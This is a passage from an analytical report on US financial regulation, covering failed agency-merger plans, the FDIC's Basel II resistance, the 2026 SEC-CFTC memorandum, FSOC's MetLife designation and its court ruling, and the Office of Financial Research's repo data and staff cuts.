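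Independent and accountable supervisors seem unlikely to cause banking crises. Rich countries with large international banks were probably more likely both to reform their supervision and to suffer in 2008. This could also explain the poor record of unified supervisors, so the correlation does not prove that unification does harm.

Eichengreen and Dincer (2011), in *Who Should Supervise*, studied 140 countries from 1998 to 2010. They found fewer bad loans in countries where an independent agency outside the central bank supervised the banks, but only tentative evidence of fewer systemic crises. They compared supervisors by whether they were part of the central bank and how independent they were, so the results have little bearing on how many supervisors a country should have.

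### When a second regulator helped

Some defenders of the American system argue that overlap between regulators protects the public, because one agency can resist another's mistakes. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors calls this "productive tension". The best example concerns Basel II, the 2004 international agreement that let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

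The Federal Reserve supported the new approach. In a trial calculation at 26 American banks, published in 2005, total required capital fell by 15.5%, and the median bank's requirement fell by about 26%. The FDIC, whose insurance fund would bear the losses if banks failed, objected. The agencies had to write the rule together, so the FDIC could hold out for changes. They did not issue the final rule until December 2007. It limited how fast a bank's requirement could fall and kept the leverage ratio, a minimum level of capital that does not depend on banks' estimates of risk. No American bank had yet used the new rule to reduce its capital when the crisis came.

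Elsewhere, regulators could approve such models without another agency's consent. The FSA approved them for Northern Rock, and the SEC had approved them for the big investment banks. These firms relied far more on short-term market funding than a typical bank did, so their failures don't show how much the FDIC's resistance helped. That resistance did at least prevent a cut in required capital just before banks needed the capital.

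Having a second regulator did not help when it agreed with the first. The FDIC had joined the 2004 decision to treat banks' conduits leniently, and the leverage ratio it defended did not cover most of the conduits' assets.

The FDIC also needed the power to act on its disagreement. At Washington Mutual it had only backup authority behind the OTS, and according to CSBS, the FDIC's own board had severely restricted that authority under the influence of the OCC and the OTS. In mid-2008 the FDIC wanted a worse rating for the thrift, but the OTS did not lower its rating until a week before the failure. That November, FDIC Chairman Sheila Bair asked why the OCC still rated Citigroup's liquidity a middling 3 when it was close to shutting the group's national banks for lack of funds. Her question was reasonable, but the government was already arranging a rescue.

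The rotation study provides a broader test. State and federal supervisors had both examined the same state banks every year before they began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks' ratings before and after the change with those of similar national banks and thrifts. After the change, the state banks received better ratings and held slightly less capital. The economists concluded that supervision had become more lenient, reasonably assuming that the stricter agency had prevailed when both examined the banks together. Overlapping supervision seems to offer much more protection when the stricter agency can insist on its view than when it must wait its turn.

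### How far each claim holds

The claim about uncovered activities best explains how losses spread. AIG's derivatives and the conduits' short-term debt turned mortgage losses into sudden demands for cash. But Congress had exempted swaps in 2000, and that exemption would have bound a single regulator too. Bank supervisors already had the power to require more capital for the guarantees behind the conduits. The division of authority helped these gaps form and persist, but merging the agencies would not by itself have closed them.

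The best evidence that important firms picked lenient supervisors is that the investment banks chose the SEC's voluntary program in 2004, while they were still building up their mortgage holdings. The Federal Reserve would probably have held them to its leverage standard, but it might not have controlled their other risks much better, given its record supervising Citigroup. Choosing lenient supervisors plausibly made some failures worse, but there is little evidence that it caused the crisis.

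Money market funds and the sponsors of most conduits had supervisors, so Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* makes a common overstatement when it describes a $60 trillion shadow banking sector almost entirely out of regulators' sight. Regulators had much less information about repo between dealers and hedge funds, and about who owed what to whom in swaps. Better reporting rules would have filled those gaps regardless of the number of agencies, although GAO found that inconsistent examinations by separate agencies make it harder to spot trends across banks. Officials also misread risks they could see, as the FSA did at Northern Rock.

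## Why plans to merge the regulators failed

Bankers, commissions and presidents have proposed merging the federal financial regulators since 1915, two years after Congress created a second bank regulator, the Federal Reserve. Brown describes more than thirty plans up to 2013 in *Prior Proposals to Consolidate Federal Financial Regulators*. Only two mergers took place. In 1989 Congress folded the insolvent insurance fund for thrifts into the FDIC, and in 2010 it abolished the OTS.

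The 1915 proposal came from a council of bankers that advised the Federal Reserve. They called the OCC redundant, but critics suspected they mainly wanted to get rid of the Comptroller, who was enforcing the banking laws aggressively. Nearly every later plan would also have taken power from a particular regulator, so both its supporters and its opponents had interests to protect.

| Plan | Main change | Outcome |
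|---|---|---|
| Hoover Commission, 1949 | The Treasury Secretary would control the OCC and the FDIC | The Senate rejected a version covering only the OCC in 1950 |
| Hunt Commission, 1971 | One new agency for national banks, one for state banks and one for deposit insurance | Congress adopted some of the commission's other ideas in 1980, but not these |
| Bush Task Group, 1984 | A Treasury agency for all national banks, the Federal Reserve for state banks and the largest holding companies, and the FDIC for insurance only | The Treasury revived many of the ideas in 1991, again without success |
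| Clinton Treasury, 1993–94 | A single commission for all banks and thrifts | The administration dropped it in May 1994 |
| Paulson Blueprint, March 2008 | A merger of the SEC and CFTC, then new agencies organized by objective | Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 but rejected most of the rest |
| Senator Dodd's first bill, 2009 | A single federal bank supervisor | Congress dropped the idea before passing the Dodd-Frank Act |

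### Reformers who wanted different mergers

Congress created the Hoover Commission, chaired by former president Herbert Hoover, in 1947 to make the government more efficient. The commission wanted fewer agencies reporting to the president, so that voters would know whom to blame when something went wrong. Two of its task forces disagreed with its plan for the banks and preferred to have the Federal Reserve supervise them.

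In 1950 President Truman asked Congress to transfer the Comptroller's powers to the Treasury Secretary. The OCC was already part of the Treasury, but the Comptroller had legal powers of his own. The American Bankers Association argued that the change would save little money, because bank fees funded the OCC. It also argued that the change might be a step towards nationalizing the banks. The Treasury Secretary planned to keep the office separate, but opponents worried about what his successors might do.

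The Hunt Commission, which President Nixon appointed in 1970, spent only eight pages on the structure of regulation. Staff of a House banking subcommittee complained that its plan would mostly rename the existing agencies. They wanted a single banking commission, leaving the FDIC to insure deposits and the Federal Reserve to run monetary policy.

Two of the country's largest banks failed in 1973 and 1974, which gave reformers a better opportunity. In 1975 the Senate Banking Committee published five papers on merging the regulators. Two favoured a new commission, one the Federal Reserve, and two the FDIC. Senator William Proxmire introduced a bill for a new commission, but it did not pass. In 1978 Congress instead created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the bank regulators agree on common standards for examinations.

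### The Federal Reserve's defence of its role

Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired the next major review, the Task Group on Regulation of Financial Services, whose members included the heads of the agencies it might reorganize. Its *Blueprint for Reform* (1984) would have moved supervision of about 9,000 state banks from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve. In return, the Federal Reserve would have given up supervision of many holding companies whose main bank had a national charter, but kept those with foreign business or more than about $12.5 billion in assets.

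Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman and a member of the group, objected to the Fed losing supervisory powers. He argued that it needed first-hand knowledge of banks to run monetary policy, and that other agencies' reports were no substitute. James Robertson, a former Fed governor, had argued the opposite since the 1960s. He thought the Fed could get the information from other agencies, and that it was dangerous for it to both run monetary policy and supervise banks. He warned that its examiners might view loans "through rose-colored glasses today and black ones tomorrow", depending on whether the Fed wanted banks to lend more or less.

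The Clinton administration's plan would have removed the Federal Reserve from most bank supervision. Eugene Ludwig, the Comptroller, claimed that a single commission would save the government $150 million to $200 million a year, but the Congressional Budget Office expected any savings to be "quite small". John LaWare, a Federal Reserve governor, published a counterproposal for two agencies. It would have given the Federal Reserve authority over roughly 7,000 more state banks.

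Greenspan (1994) presented the Federal Reserve's case to the Senate Banking Committee in March. The administration replied that the Federal Reserve examined only six of the 25 largest banks. Under the Clinton plan, the Federal Reserve could have joined examinations of all the largest banks, so it might have learned more than it did as a supervisor. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (1994) supported reducing the number of agencies but treated the Federal Reserve's role as a question for Congress to resolve first. The administration gave up on the plan in May, when health-care reform and two other banking bills were occupying important committees.

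The events of 2008 partly supported the Federal Reserve's argument, because it had to lend to Bear Stearns and AIG without having supervised either. Regular access to other agencies' examinations might have prepared it almost as well as supervising them itself. LaWare's counterproposal makes it hard to separate the Federal Reserve's concern about monetary policy from its interest in keeping its powers.

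### Banks that valued a choice

State banks had a financial reason to oppose the Clinton plan. National banks paid the OCC for their examinations, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve examined state banks for free. Under the plan, state banks with more than $1 billion of assets would have had to start paying for federal supervision. The new commission would have charged them at most half the national rate, and only on assets above $1 billion. If the national rate were flat, a state bank with $3 billion of assets would have paid up to a third of what a national bank of that size paid.

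The American Bankers Association objected mainly that a single federal regulator would turn the choice between state and national charters into "a distinction without a difference". Greenspan valued the choice because a bank could escape a regulator that treated it arbitrarily, but it also lets a bank escape one that is strict. Mercatus Center's *Consolidating Bank Supervisors* notes that rules now limit switching by a poorly performing bank while a supervisor is making it correct its problems, but other banks are generally free to switch.

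Firms also tend to prefer a regulator they already know. From 1995, Congress considered plans to merge the OTS into the OCC. Thrifts opposed the plans because they expected the combined agency to favour their competitors, the banks. Several investment banks and other groups that owned thrifts also opposed them.

Other critics feared giving one agency so much power. The economist Milton Friedman attacked a 1961 plan to move all federal bank supervision to the Federal Reserve, because he saw no effective check on the power it would create. The Justice Department warned in the 1970s that a single regulator would come to protect the firms it oversaw. A mistake by a sole supervisor could also affect every bank at once. The FDIC's resistance to the Basel II capital rules before 2008 is the best evidence for this concern, since a merged agency might have let banks cut their capital sooner.

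According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), a key reason the regulators were not merged was that most policymakers still thought the existing structure was sound despite several crises. The plans' supporters had done little to prove otherwise, since few of them estimated the costs of a merger and the savings they promised were usually small or uncertain.

### Why the SEC and CFTC stayed apart

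Rivalry between congressional committees cannot easily explain why plans to merge the bank regulators failed, because the Senate and House banking committees oversee all of those regulators. Such rivalry matters much more for the CFTC, which the agriculture committees oversee.

The idea of merging the SEC and the CFTC gained attention after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady concluded that one agency should coordinate the most important rules for stocks and futures. It suggested the Federal Reserve, but the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, did not want the job. The SEC and the CFTC then spent more than two years arguing over which was more to blame for the crash and which should regulate stock-index futures. Brady, by then Treasury Secretary, suggested moving at least part of the CFTC into the SEC.

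In 1995 Representative Ron Wyden introduced a bill to merge the two agencies. To avoid a fight, the bill would have let every committee that oversaw either agency oversee the new one. The House referred the bill to its banking, commerce and agriculture committees. One banking subcommittee held three hearings, but no committee approved the bill.

The agencies also objected, because a badly drafted clause seemed to let the president revoke their rules. A GAO official told Congress that a merger would reduce uncertainty about new products but save little money. He added that Congress would still have to clarify the underlying laws, since a merged agency would inherit separate rules for securities and futures. Another merger bill, in 2013, did not address committee oversight and also did not become law.

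Wyden's bill suggests that protecting the committees' formal jurisdiction was not enough. A committee that shares an agency with others has less influence over it, and perhaps less appeal to donors. Banks gave heavily to agriculture committee members when Congress was writing the swaps law, but I know of no evidence that donations blocked a particular merger.

### What Congress changed after 2008

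Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's staff began work on his Blueprint in 2007, when many officials feared that New York was losing financial business to London and wanted simpler, often lighter regulation. Under the plan, the Federal Reserve would eventually look after market stability, a second agency would supervise the solvency of banks and insurers, and a third would regulate how firms treated customers. Two smaller bodies would handle guarantees for customers and public companies' disclosures.

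The Treasury's plan would have addressed a weakness in the system, because a product's legal category would no longer have decided which agency was responsible for it. But the Treasury released the plan in March 2008, the month Bear Stearns collapsed, when support for loosening rules was fading. Paulson later wrote that Congress should not make major changes while the financial system was under strain.

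In 2009 the Obama administration proposed a smaller consolidation, which would have merged the OTS with the OCC but left the Federal Reserve and the FDIC with their banks and kept the SEC and CFTC separate. Senator Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, proposed moving all federal bank supervision into one agency. According to American Banker's *The tortured history of reg restructuring proposals*, his bill threatened to antagonize small banks, large banks, the administration, House Democrats, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The single supervisor proved unpopular, and Congress left it out of the final law.

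The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed the list of agencies in four main ways:

- It abolished the OTS. The OCC took over federal thrifts, the FDIC took over state thrifts, and the Federal Reserve took over their parent companies.
- It created the CFPB to write and enforce rules on consumer finance, a job that had been spread across several agencies. The bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, which funds it, but operates independently.
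- It created a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system, with a research office to support it.
- It created a Federal Insurance Office in the Treasury, which monitors insurers but does not regulate them.

The crisis made reform possible but did not weaken every agency equally. The OTS had supervised AIG, Countrywide, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, so it had few defenders left, and some of its largest fee-paying firms had failed or been sold. The thrifts' insurance fund had been in a similar position in the 1980s. The FDIC suggested absorbing it in 1983, but Congress agreed only after the fund had become insolvent twice. Both agencies had visibly failed by the time they were merged into others. The Federal Reserve and the OCC also had poor records, notably at Citigroup, but they had far more allies.

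### The overlap GAO found in 2016

GAO concluded in 2016 that the Dodd-Frank Act had generally left the regulatory structure unchanged. It reviewed the law and earlier audits, interviewed officials, and held four discussion groups with former regulators, industry representatives and other experts. It found that the SEC and the CFTC regulated similar activities under rules that were sometimes duplicative or inconsistent. Separate rules for swaps and security-based swaps could make those markets less efficient. In insurance, differences in how states licensed agents and approved policies raised insurers' costs and left some consumers better protected than others.

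GAO asked Congress to consider several options for changing the regulatory structure but did not recommend a particular one. The options included merging some of the bank supervisors, combining oversight of securities and derivatives, and giving the CFPB the consumer protection powers over large banks that the bank supervisors still held. GAO also asked the Federal Reserve and the new research office to coordinate their separate monitoring of risks. Both agreed and had carried out the recommendations by 2018.

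In February 2026, GAO still classed its request to Congress about the regulatory structure as "partially addressed". It credited two laws, neither of which merged any agencies. One made federal officials seek agreement with state insurance regulators before taking positions in international talks, and the other let the SEC and the CFTC fund a joint advisory committee.

### The 2026 agreement between the SEC and the CFTC

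Cooperation requires much less of Congress than a merger does, but its success depends on the people involved. Brown reports that the examination council created in 1978 worked well or badly depending largely on who represented each agency.

On March 11, 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins and CFTC Chairman Michael Selig signed a memorandum of understanding on their shared markets, replacing one from 2018 (Riely, Boyle and colleagues, 2026, *SEC and CFTC Enter Historic Memorandum of Understanding, Launch Joint Harmonization Initiative*). The agencies promised to communicate in good faith, respect each other's mandates and avoid a "turf war". The memorandum is not binding and does not change either agency's legal authority (Foley & Lardner, 2026).

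For firms that answer to both agencies, the memorandum includes plans to coordinate examinations, share the findings, and confer before bringing parallel charges, according to *SEC and CFTC Sign Landmark Memorandum of Understanding on Regulatory Harmonization* (Valdez, Wink and colleagues, 2026). Valdez, Wink and colleagues expect that the agencies could also make it easier for one "super-app" to offer both securities and derivatives. A firm offering both may now have to satisfy two sets of rules for similar services.

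The SEC and CFTC also started a Joint Harmonization Initiative. Its subjects include product definitions, clearing, margin, and the burdens on exchanges and brokers registered with both agencies, according to Orrick's *CFTC and SEC announce memorandum of understanding on regulatory harmonization* (2026). *Documenting Harmony* (2026) mentions that the CFTC might move into the SEC's headquarters in Washington.

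Closer cooperation could settle some disputes much faster than the twelve years the agencies took to change the margin on single-stock futures. But if one agency relies on the other's examination, or persuades it not to bring charges, the public loses some of the benefit of having a second regulator.

The memorandum cannot change the legal boundary between the agencies; only Congress can, as it did when it enacted the Shad-Johnson Accord in 1982. A future chairman could also abandon the memorandum. Even if the two agencies cooperate perfectly, both may lack authority over a product. By October 2026 the CFTC was writing crypto rules without waiting for Congress, but Daodu (2026), in *CFTC Chairman Expresses Disappointment with Congress While Advancing Crypto Regulations*, warned that the limits of the agency's authority could leave millions of traders exposed.

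### Bank merger plans under the second Trump administration

After the 2024 election, President Trump's transition team reportedly considered merging the main bank regulators. One idea was to abolish the FDIC and move deposit insurance to the Treasury. In American Banker's *Politics, history, hubris*, the historian Peter Conti-Brown said that banks and lawmakers generally supported the existing system.

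In 2025 Banking Dive described reports that the White House wanted to consolidate the bank regulators without Congress. Konrad Alt, a co-founder of the advisory firm Klaros Group, told it that nobody starting from scratch would want the current system, but that "the forces of the status quo are strong". The White House can appoint officials who coordinate their policies, but a full merger would need a new law because Congress established the agencies and their powers by law. In 2026 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were still separate, and each was writing its own rules for stablecoins.

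## The Financial Stability Oversight Council and the Office of Financial Research

Congress kept the agencies separate in 2010, so it created two bodies through the Dodd-Frank Act to catch risks that crossed agency boundaries. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings the agencies' heads together and can put individual firms under federal supervision. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the Treasury, collects and analyses data for the council.

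### The council's votes and powers

The council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal regulators, and an insurance expert whom the president appoints. The directors of the OFR and the Federal Insurance Office take part without a vote, as do three state officials, one each for insurance, banking and securities.

The council cannot write rules for its member agencies or overrule them. It can publicly recommend that an agency tighten its rules, and the agency must then do so or explain in writing why not. The council began this process for money market funds in 2012 but never made a final recommendation.

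The council's strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve, which must then set standards for the company's capital, liquidity and risk management and require it to plan for its own orderly failure. At least two-thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, as FSOC (2026) notes in a proposal to revise its procedures. With all ten seats filled, a designation needs seven votes, and the Secretary can block it alone.

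Designation does not depend on a firm's charter or consent. Before 2008, a council with this power could have put the big investment banks and AIG under Federal Reserve supervision if it had seen the danger in time and enough members had agreed.

### How the council designated MetLife

MetLife, one of the country's largest life insurers, left the Federal Reserve's supervision in early 2013, when it sold its bank's deposits and gave up its status as a bank holding company. That left state insurance departments as its main American regulators. In July 2013 the council told MetLife that it was considering designating the company.

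Rosemary Collyer, the federal judge in MetLife's later lawsuit, described the council's process in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). MetLife had already passed through two internal stages, without knowing it, when it first heard from the council. In the first stage, the council screened a broad group of firms and advanced those that had at least $50 billion of assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. In the second, staff studied public information and regulators' files.

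The third stage was an in-depth review, in which the company could respond. MetLife's representatives met staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council proposed the designation in September 2014 and held a hearing in November. It approved the designation on December 18 by nine votes to one, with the insurance expert voting against.

The council can designate a company if it finds that "material financial distress" at the company, or the company's size, connections or mix of activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. It used only the first of these grounds for MetLife. It also had to weigh ten factors listed in the law, including the company's borrowing, its reliance on short-term funding, and how closely other agencies already regulated it.

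The council argued that distress at MetLife could spread in two ways. Firms with money at stake in MetLife could suffer losses, as could the holders of $30.6 billion of securities backed by funding agreements, which are contracts on which an insurer pays interest much as a bank does on a deposit. MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly, which would lower the value of similar assets held by others.

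### The 2016 ruling on likelihood, damage and cost

MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer cancelled the designation in March 2016. A court may ask only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that agencies usually pass, but she found three faults in this one.

One of the faults Judge Collyer found was that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into distress. The council's 2012 guidance had sorted the legal factors into six categories and promised to use three of them, including leverage, to judge how vulnerable a company was. In MetLife's case, the council used all six only to judge what would happen if distress occurred. It said that estimating the likelihood of distress would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold, and it denied having changed its approach. Collyer replied that an agency may change its policy but must admit the change and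 give good reasons.

The council had also promised to call a firm a threat only if its distress could significantly damage the broader economy. Collyer found that the council had added up others' exposure to MetLife without estimating how much they would lose. For instance, it had refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral. If MetLife owes a lender $100 and has pledged $90 of collateral that keeps its value, the lender can lose no more than $10. The council answered that lenders would sell the collateral and push down prices, so collateral would move the risk elsewhere without removing it. Forced sales did spread losses this way in 2008, but the council did not estimate the size of either effect.

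The last fault was the council's refusal to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Dodd-Frank Act doesn't mention cost in this context, but it requires the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. In 2015 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* that a similar instruction to regulate where "appropriate" required an agency to consider cost. Collyer reasoned that cost was also related to risk, because the council had no answer to MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken the company. The council objected that any costs would come from standards the Federal Reserve had yet to write. She rejected this because the council had originally given a different reason for ignoring cost, which was that it was irrelevant.

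The council could have fixed the first two faults by rewriting its guidance or explaining itself better. A duty to weigh costs is harder to satisfy, because the benefit of designation is a small reduction in the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose designating a firm lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion crisis by 0.1 percentage points. The designation is worth $1 billion a year. If it lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, it is worth $100 million a year. There have been too few crises to tell which figure is right.

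Estimates of the likelihood of failure have a similar weakness. An honest estimate based on AIG's models would have been low until mid-2007, when designation could still have helped. But if the council ignores likelihood, it can designate almost any very large firm, since any such firm's failure would hurt somebody.

The council appealed. FSOC's *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2016) stressed that the country's chief financial regulators had reached a collective judgment, set out over 341 pages, after considering MetLife's submissions. The Trump administration then ordered a review of designations, and in January 2018 the appeals court dismissed the case at both sides' request. As a result, no higher court has decided whether the council must weigh costs, and the district judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

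### How the other three firms left

The council had designated three companies before MetLife: AIG and General Electric Capital, GE's lending arm, in July 2013, and the insurer Prudential that September.

GE Capital had relied heavily on commercial paper in 2008 and needed a government guarantee to keep borrowing. In 2015 GE began selling most of the business. The sales cut GE Capital's assets by more than half, and the council therefore lifted its designation in June 2016. This is the best evidence that designation changed a firm's behaviour, although GE also had commercial reasons to leave finance.

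The council released AIG from its designation in September 2017, with three members opposed. Since the crisis, AIG had sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses and reduced its debts and derivatives. The council released Prudential in October 2018, although the company had more assets than when it was designated. Its release owed less to changes in the company than to the council's revised view of how quickly policyholders would withdraw money and how far state supervision would contain the damage.

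The Federal Reserve wrote tailored standards only for GE Capital. It proposed standards for the insurers in 2016 but did not finish them before the last insurer lost its designation.

### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

The council has revised its approach to designation with each change of administration since 2017.

| Version | First step | Likelihood of distress | Cost-benefit analysis | Threat that justifies designation | Firms designated |
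|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Review of individual firms | Vulnerability to distress, which the council then left out for MetLife | No | "Significant damage" to the economy | Four |
| 2019 | Review of activities across the market | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy | None |
| 2023 | Whatever suits the risk | No | No | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | None |
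| 2026 (proposed) | Review of activities across the market | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy | – |

The members approved the 2019 version unanimously (regreport.info, *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more*, 2019). Under its activities-based approach, the council first looks for risky products or practices and asks the existing regulators to deal with them. It considers designating a firm only if that fails, for example because no agency has jurisdiction. This approach treats competitors alike and uses the regulators' expertise, but it can take much longer than a designation if an agency is reluctant to act.

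The Biden administration's council dropped that order of priority in November 2023, along with the tests of likelihood and cost. It then designated no companies in its remaining 14 months. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of the agencies' inspectors general, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, though its charter required quarterly meetings. The council said that it had no company to review and that other committees were watching for risks. The auditors accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter. Removing the tests of likelihood and cost led to no new designations, so they cannot be the only obstacle.

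In March 2026 the council proposed to restore most of the 2019 version. The law firm Debevoise expects the change to make designation slower and harder (*Back to the Future*, 2026). ICI, the mutual fund industry's association, welcomed the plan in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). The council would not have to show that a company's distress is reasonably likely, and it would estimate that likelihood assuming general financial stress and a weak economy. This partly answers the objection that a firm like AIG looks safe in good times.

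Under new provisions in the proposal, the council could also write to an agency about a risk and set a deadline for it to reply with a plan, and it would tell a company under review what steps might remove the threat. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the council would also count impediments to economic growth among the possible risks to financial stability for the first time. Weak growth causes loan losses, but this change would also give the council a reason to seek looser rules in the name of stability. The council had not made the proposal final by July 30, 2026, when the inspectors general reported.

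### The data that nobody had in 2008

According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*, Congress created the OFR because senior officials found during the crisis that they knew too little about finance outside the banks. Records of swaps and much repo were missing, and different banks' files could list the same company under different names, which made it hard to total exposures to Lehman's many subsidiaries.

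The OFR can require data from any financial company and can issue a subpoena if the company refuses. It must first check whether another regulator already has what it needs.

One of the OFR's early projects was developing the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code unique to each legal entity worldwide, with other US and foreign regulators. The first codes appeared in 2012. If five banks each report lending $2 billion to a fund under the same code, a regulator can immediately see that the fund owes them $10 billion. According to OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, the number of codes issued rose from just under 2 million in 2021 to more than 3 million in 2025.

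The codes help only where regulators make firms use them. Agencies wrote financial data standards into seven rules in fiscal year 2024 and none in fiscal year 2025. The OFR attributed the drop to the administration's deregulation.

The office also publishes a Hedge Fund Monitor, which tracks hedge funds' borrowing and investments. Much of its data comes from confidential reports that larger private fund advisers have filed with the SEC since 2012. Regulators can see individual funds' reports, while the public sees only totals.

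### The 2024 rule on uncleared bilateral repo

The New York Fed already had figures for the tri-party repo market when, in 2019, the OFR began collecting data on repo that passes through a clearinghouse. The remaining gap in the data was repo agreed directly between two parties, without a clearinghouse or tri-party custodian. Gorton and colleagues had inferred that much of the 2008 run took place outside the tri-party market, but had no direct data to confirm it.

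In 2022 the OFR ran a pilot survey of nine dealers. Most of the uncleared loans against Treasury securities in the sample had no haircut. Some of these loans were safer than they looked because the two parties had other trades that offset them.

The OFR adopted a permanent reporting rule for non-centrally cleared bilateral repo in May 2024. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Adopts Reporting Rules for Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Transactions* (2024) describes two groups that must report. The first is registered securities dealers that borrow an average of at least $10 billion in this market, counting guarantees they give. The second is financial companies, such as hedge fund advisers, with more than $1 billion of assets that borrow at least $10 billion from lenders other than dealers.

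Suppose a dealer lends a hedge fund $99 million overnight against $100 million of Treasury bonds. The dealer's daily file will show both parties, the dates, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral. OFR's *NCCBR Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 32 data items for each loan. Even if the fund is too small to report, the loan appears because a dealer that meets the threshold must report all its trades in this market. If the fund also borrows from five other large dealers, the OFR can add up the loans. The office cannot see a loan between two firms that both fall below the threshold.

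The first dealers reported data on non-centrally cleared bilateral repos to the OFR in December 2024, more than 16 years after Lehman failed. The second group was due to start in April 2025, but the OFR moved the deadline to June 30, according to regreport.info's *Some non-centrally cleared bilateral repo data reporters get more time to comply* (2025). The OFR then granted some of those firms a limited waiver, which it announced on its page *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data*.

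The collection added more than $5 trillion of repo to the $7 trillion that regulators could already see. Regulators can now check which borrowers depend on the same lenders and how haircuts change from day to day. But the rule does not require any haircut, so another agency would have to act on the findings.

### Archegos as a test case

Archegos Capital Management was a family office that invested Bill Hwang's fortune. The Dodd-Frank Act exempted family offices from registering as investment advisers, so Archegos did not file the reports that hedge fund advisers do. It made most of its bets through total return swaps on individual stocks. In such a swap, a bank pays its client any gain on the stock, while the client pays the bank interest and covers any loss. The bank usually buys the stock to protect itself, so it appears to be the investor.

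Between March 2020 and March 2021, Archegos's own money grew from about $1.5 billion to $36 billion, and its positions grew from about $10 billion to $160 billion. Those positions were concentrated in a few companies. Its bets on the media company ViacomCBS equalled more than half of the company's freely traded shares. Each bank knew about its own swaps with Archegos but not the total.

At that size, a fall of less than 23% across the portfolio would have used up all of Archegos's money. On March 22, 2021, ViacomCBS announced a sale of new shares, and its share price dropped. Within days Archegos could not pay its banks, which rushed to sell the stocks they held against the swaps. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $0.9 billion and UBS about $0.8 billion. Goldman Sachs sold early and lost little.

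Swaps on stocks had existed since the late 1980s. Born raised the idea of reporting rules in 1998, and Congress ordered reporting in July 2010. But the SEC, which oversees swaps on single stocks, did not require reports until November 8, 2021, almost nine years after the CFTC and more than seven months after Archegos failed.

With those reports, the SEC could have added up Archegos's positions across its banks. Archegos is therefore a good example of harm from a gap that Congress had tried to close, and that stayed open partly because swaps were split between two agencies. But European rules had required swap reports for years, and no regulator used that data to stop Archegos, although the European Securities and Markets Authority later used it to trace how the positions had grown.

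The banks could also have protected themselves without knowing Archegos's total positions. Credit Suisse held margin of only about 7.5% against many of its Archegos swaps, and its staff knew the positions were concentrated. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in a case that included lies to the banks about his holdings. Earlier reporting would have made those lies easier to catch, but only if someone had checked the reports.

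### Cuts to the research office

The OFR has had political opponents for most of its existence. In 2017 the House passed a bill to abolish it. The first Trump administration laid off 40 of its staff in August 2018, according to Competition Policy International's *Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*. The office grew again under President Biden and had 205 employees by January 2025. A wave of resignations left 109 in September 2025, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

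In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to end the office's funding through the year's main tax and spending bill, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a bill of that kind, but the Treasury continued to shrink the office. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reported that layoffs due by mid-May 2026 would leave about 70 people. The data team had already fallen to a few people.

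The OFR spent $119 million in fiscal 2024 and expects to spend $62 million in 2027. Fees on large financial companies pay for the office, so the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit. The office says it is using AI to work more efficiently and will share more support services with the Treasury. American Banker's *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* argued that cutting two-thirds of the staff would do nearly as much harm as abolishing the office.

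The complaint about duplication has some force for the office's research, since the Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists who study many of the same markets. It is much weaker for the data collections, because no other agency had daily figures on uncleared bilateral repo, and someone must check the files and pursue firms that report badly.

A House bill introduced in January 2026 would set minimum budgets and staffing for FSOC and the Office of Financial Research, including a staff of at least 48 for FSOC, according to congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026). FSOC planned for 30 people in fiscal 2027. At a September 2026 meeting, it approved a $9.3 million budget for its own office and its insurance expert's office, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). Treasury staff said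 at the meeting that the financial system remained resilient.

### What officials can see of nonbank lending

According to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, nonbanks held roughly $257 trillion at the end of 2024, about half of the world's financial assets. That total includes pension funds and insurers, many of which face little risk of a run. The board's narrower measure, which covers activities with bank-like risks, is less than a third of that total.

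Private credit has drawn the most attention in recent years. Private credit funds raise money mostly from large investors, such as pension funds and insurers, and lend it directly to companies. Federal Reserve researchers estimated the American market at about $1.3 trillion in mid-2024. Most investors commit their money for years, so the funds are much less exposed to runs than money market funds or conduits were in 2008. But many funds also borrow from banks, and some newer ones let individuals withdraw part of their money each quarter.

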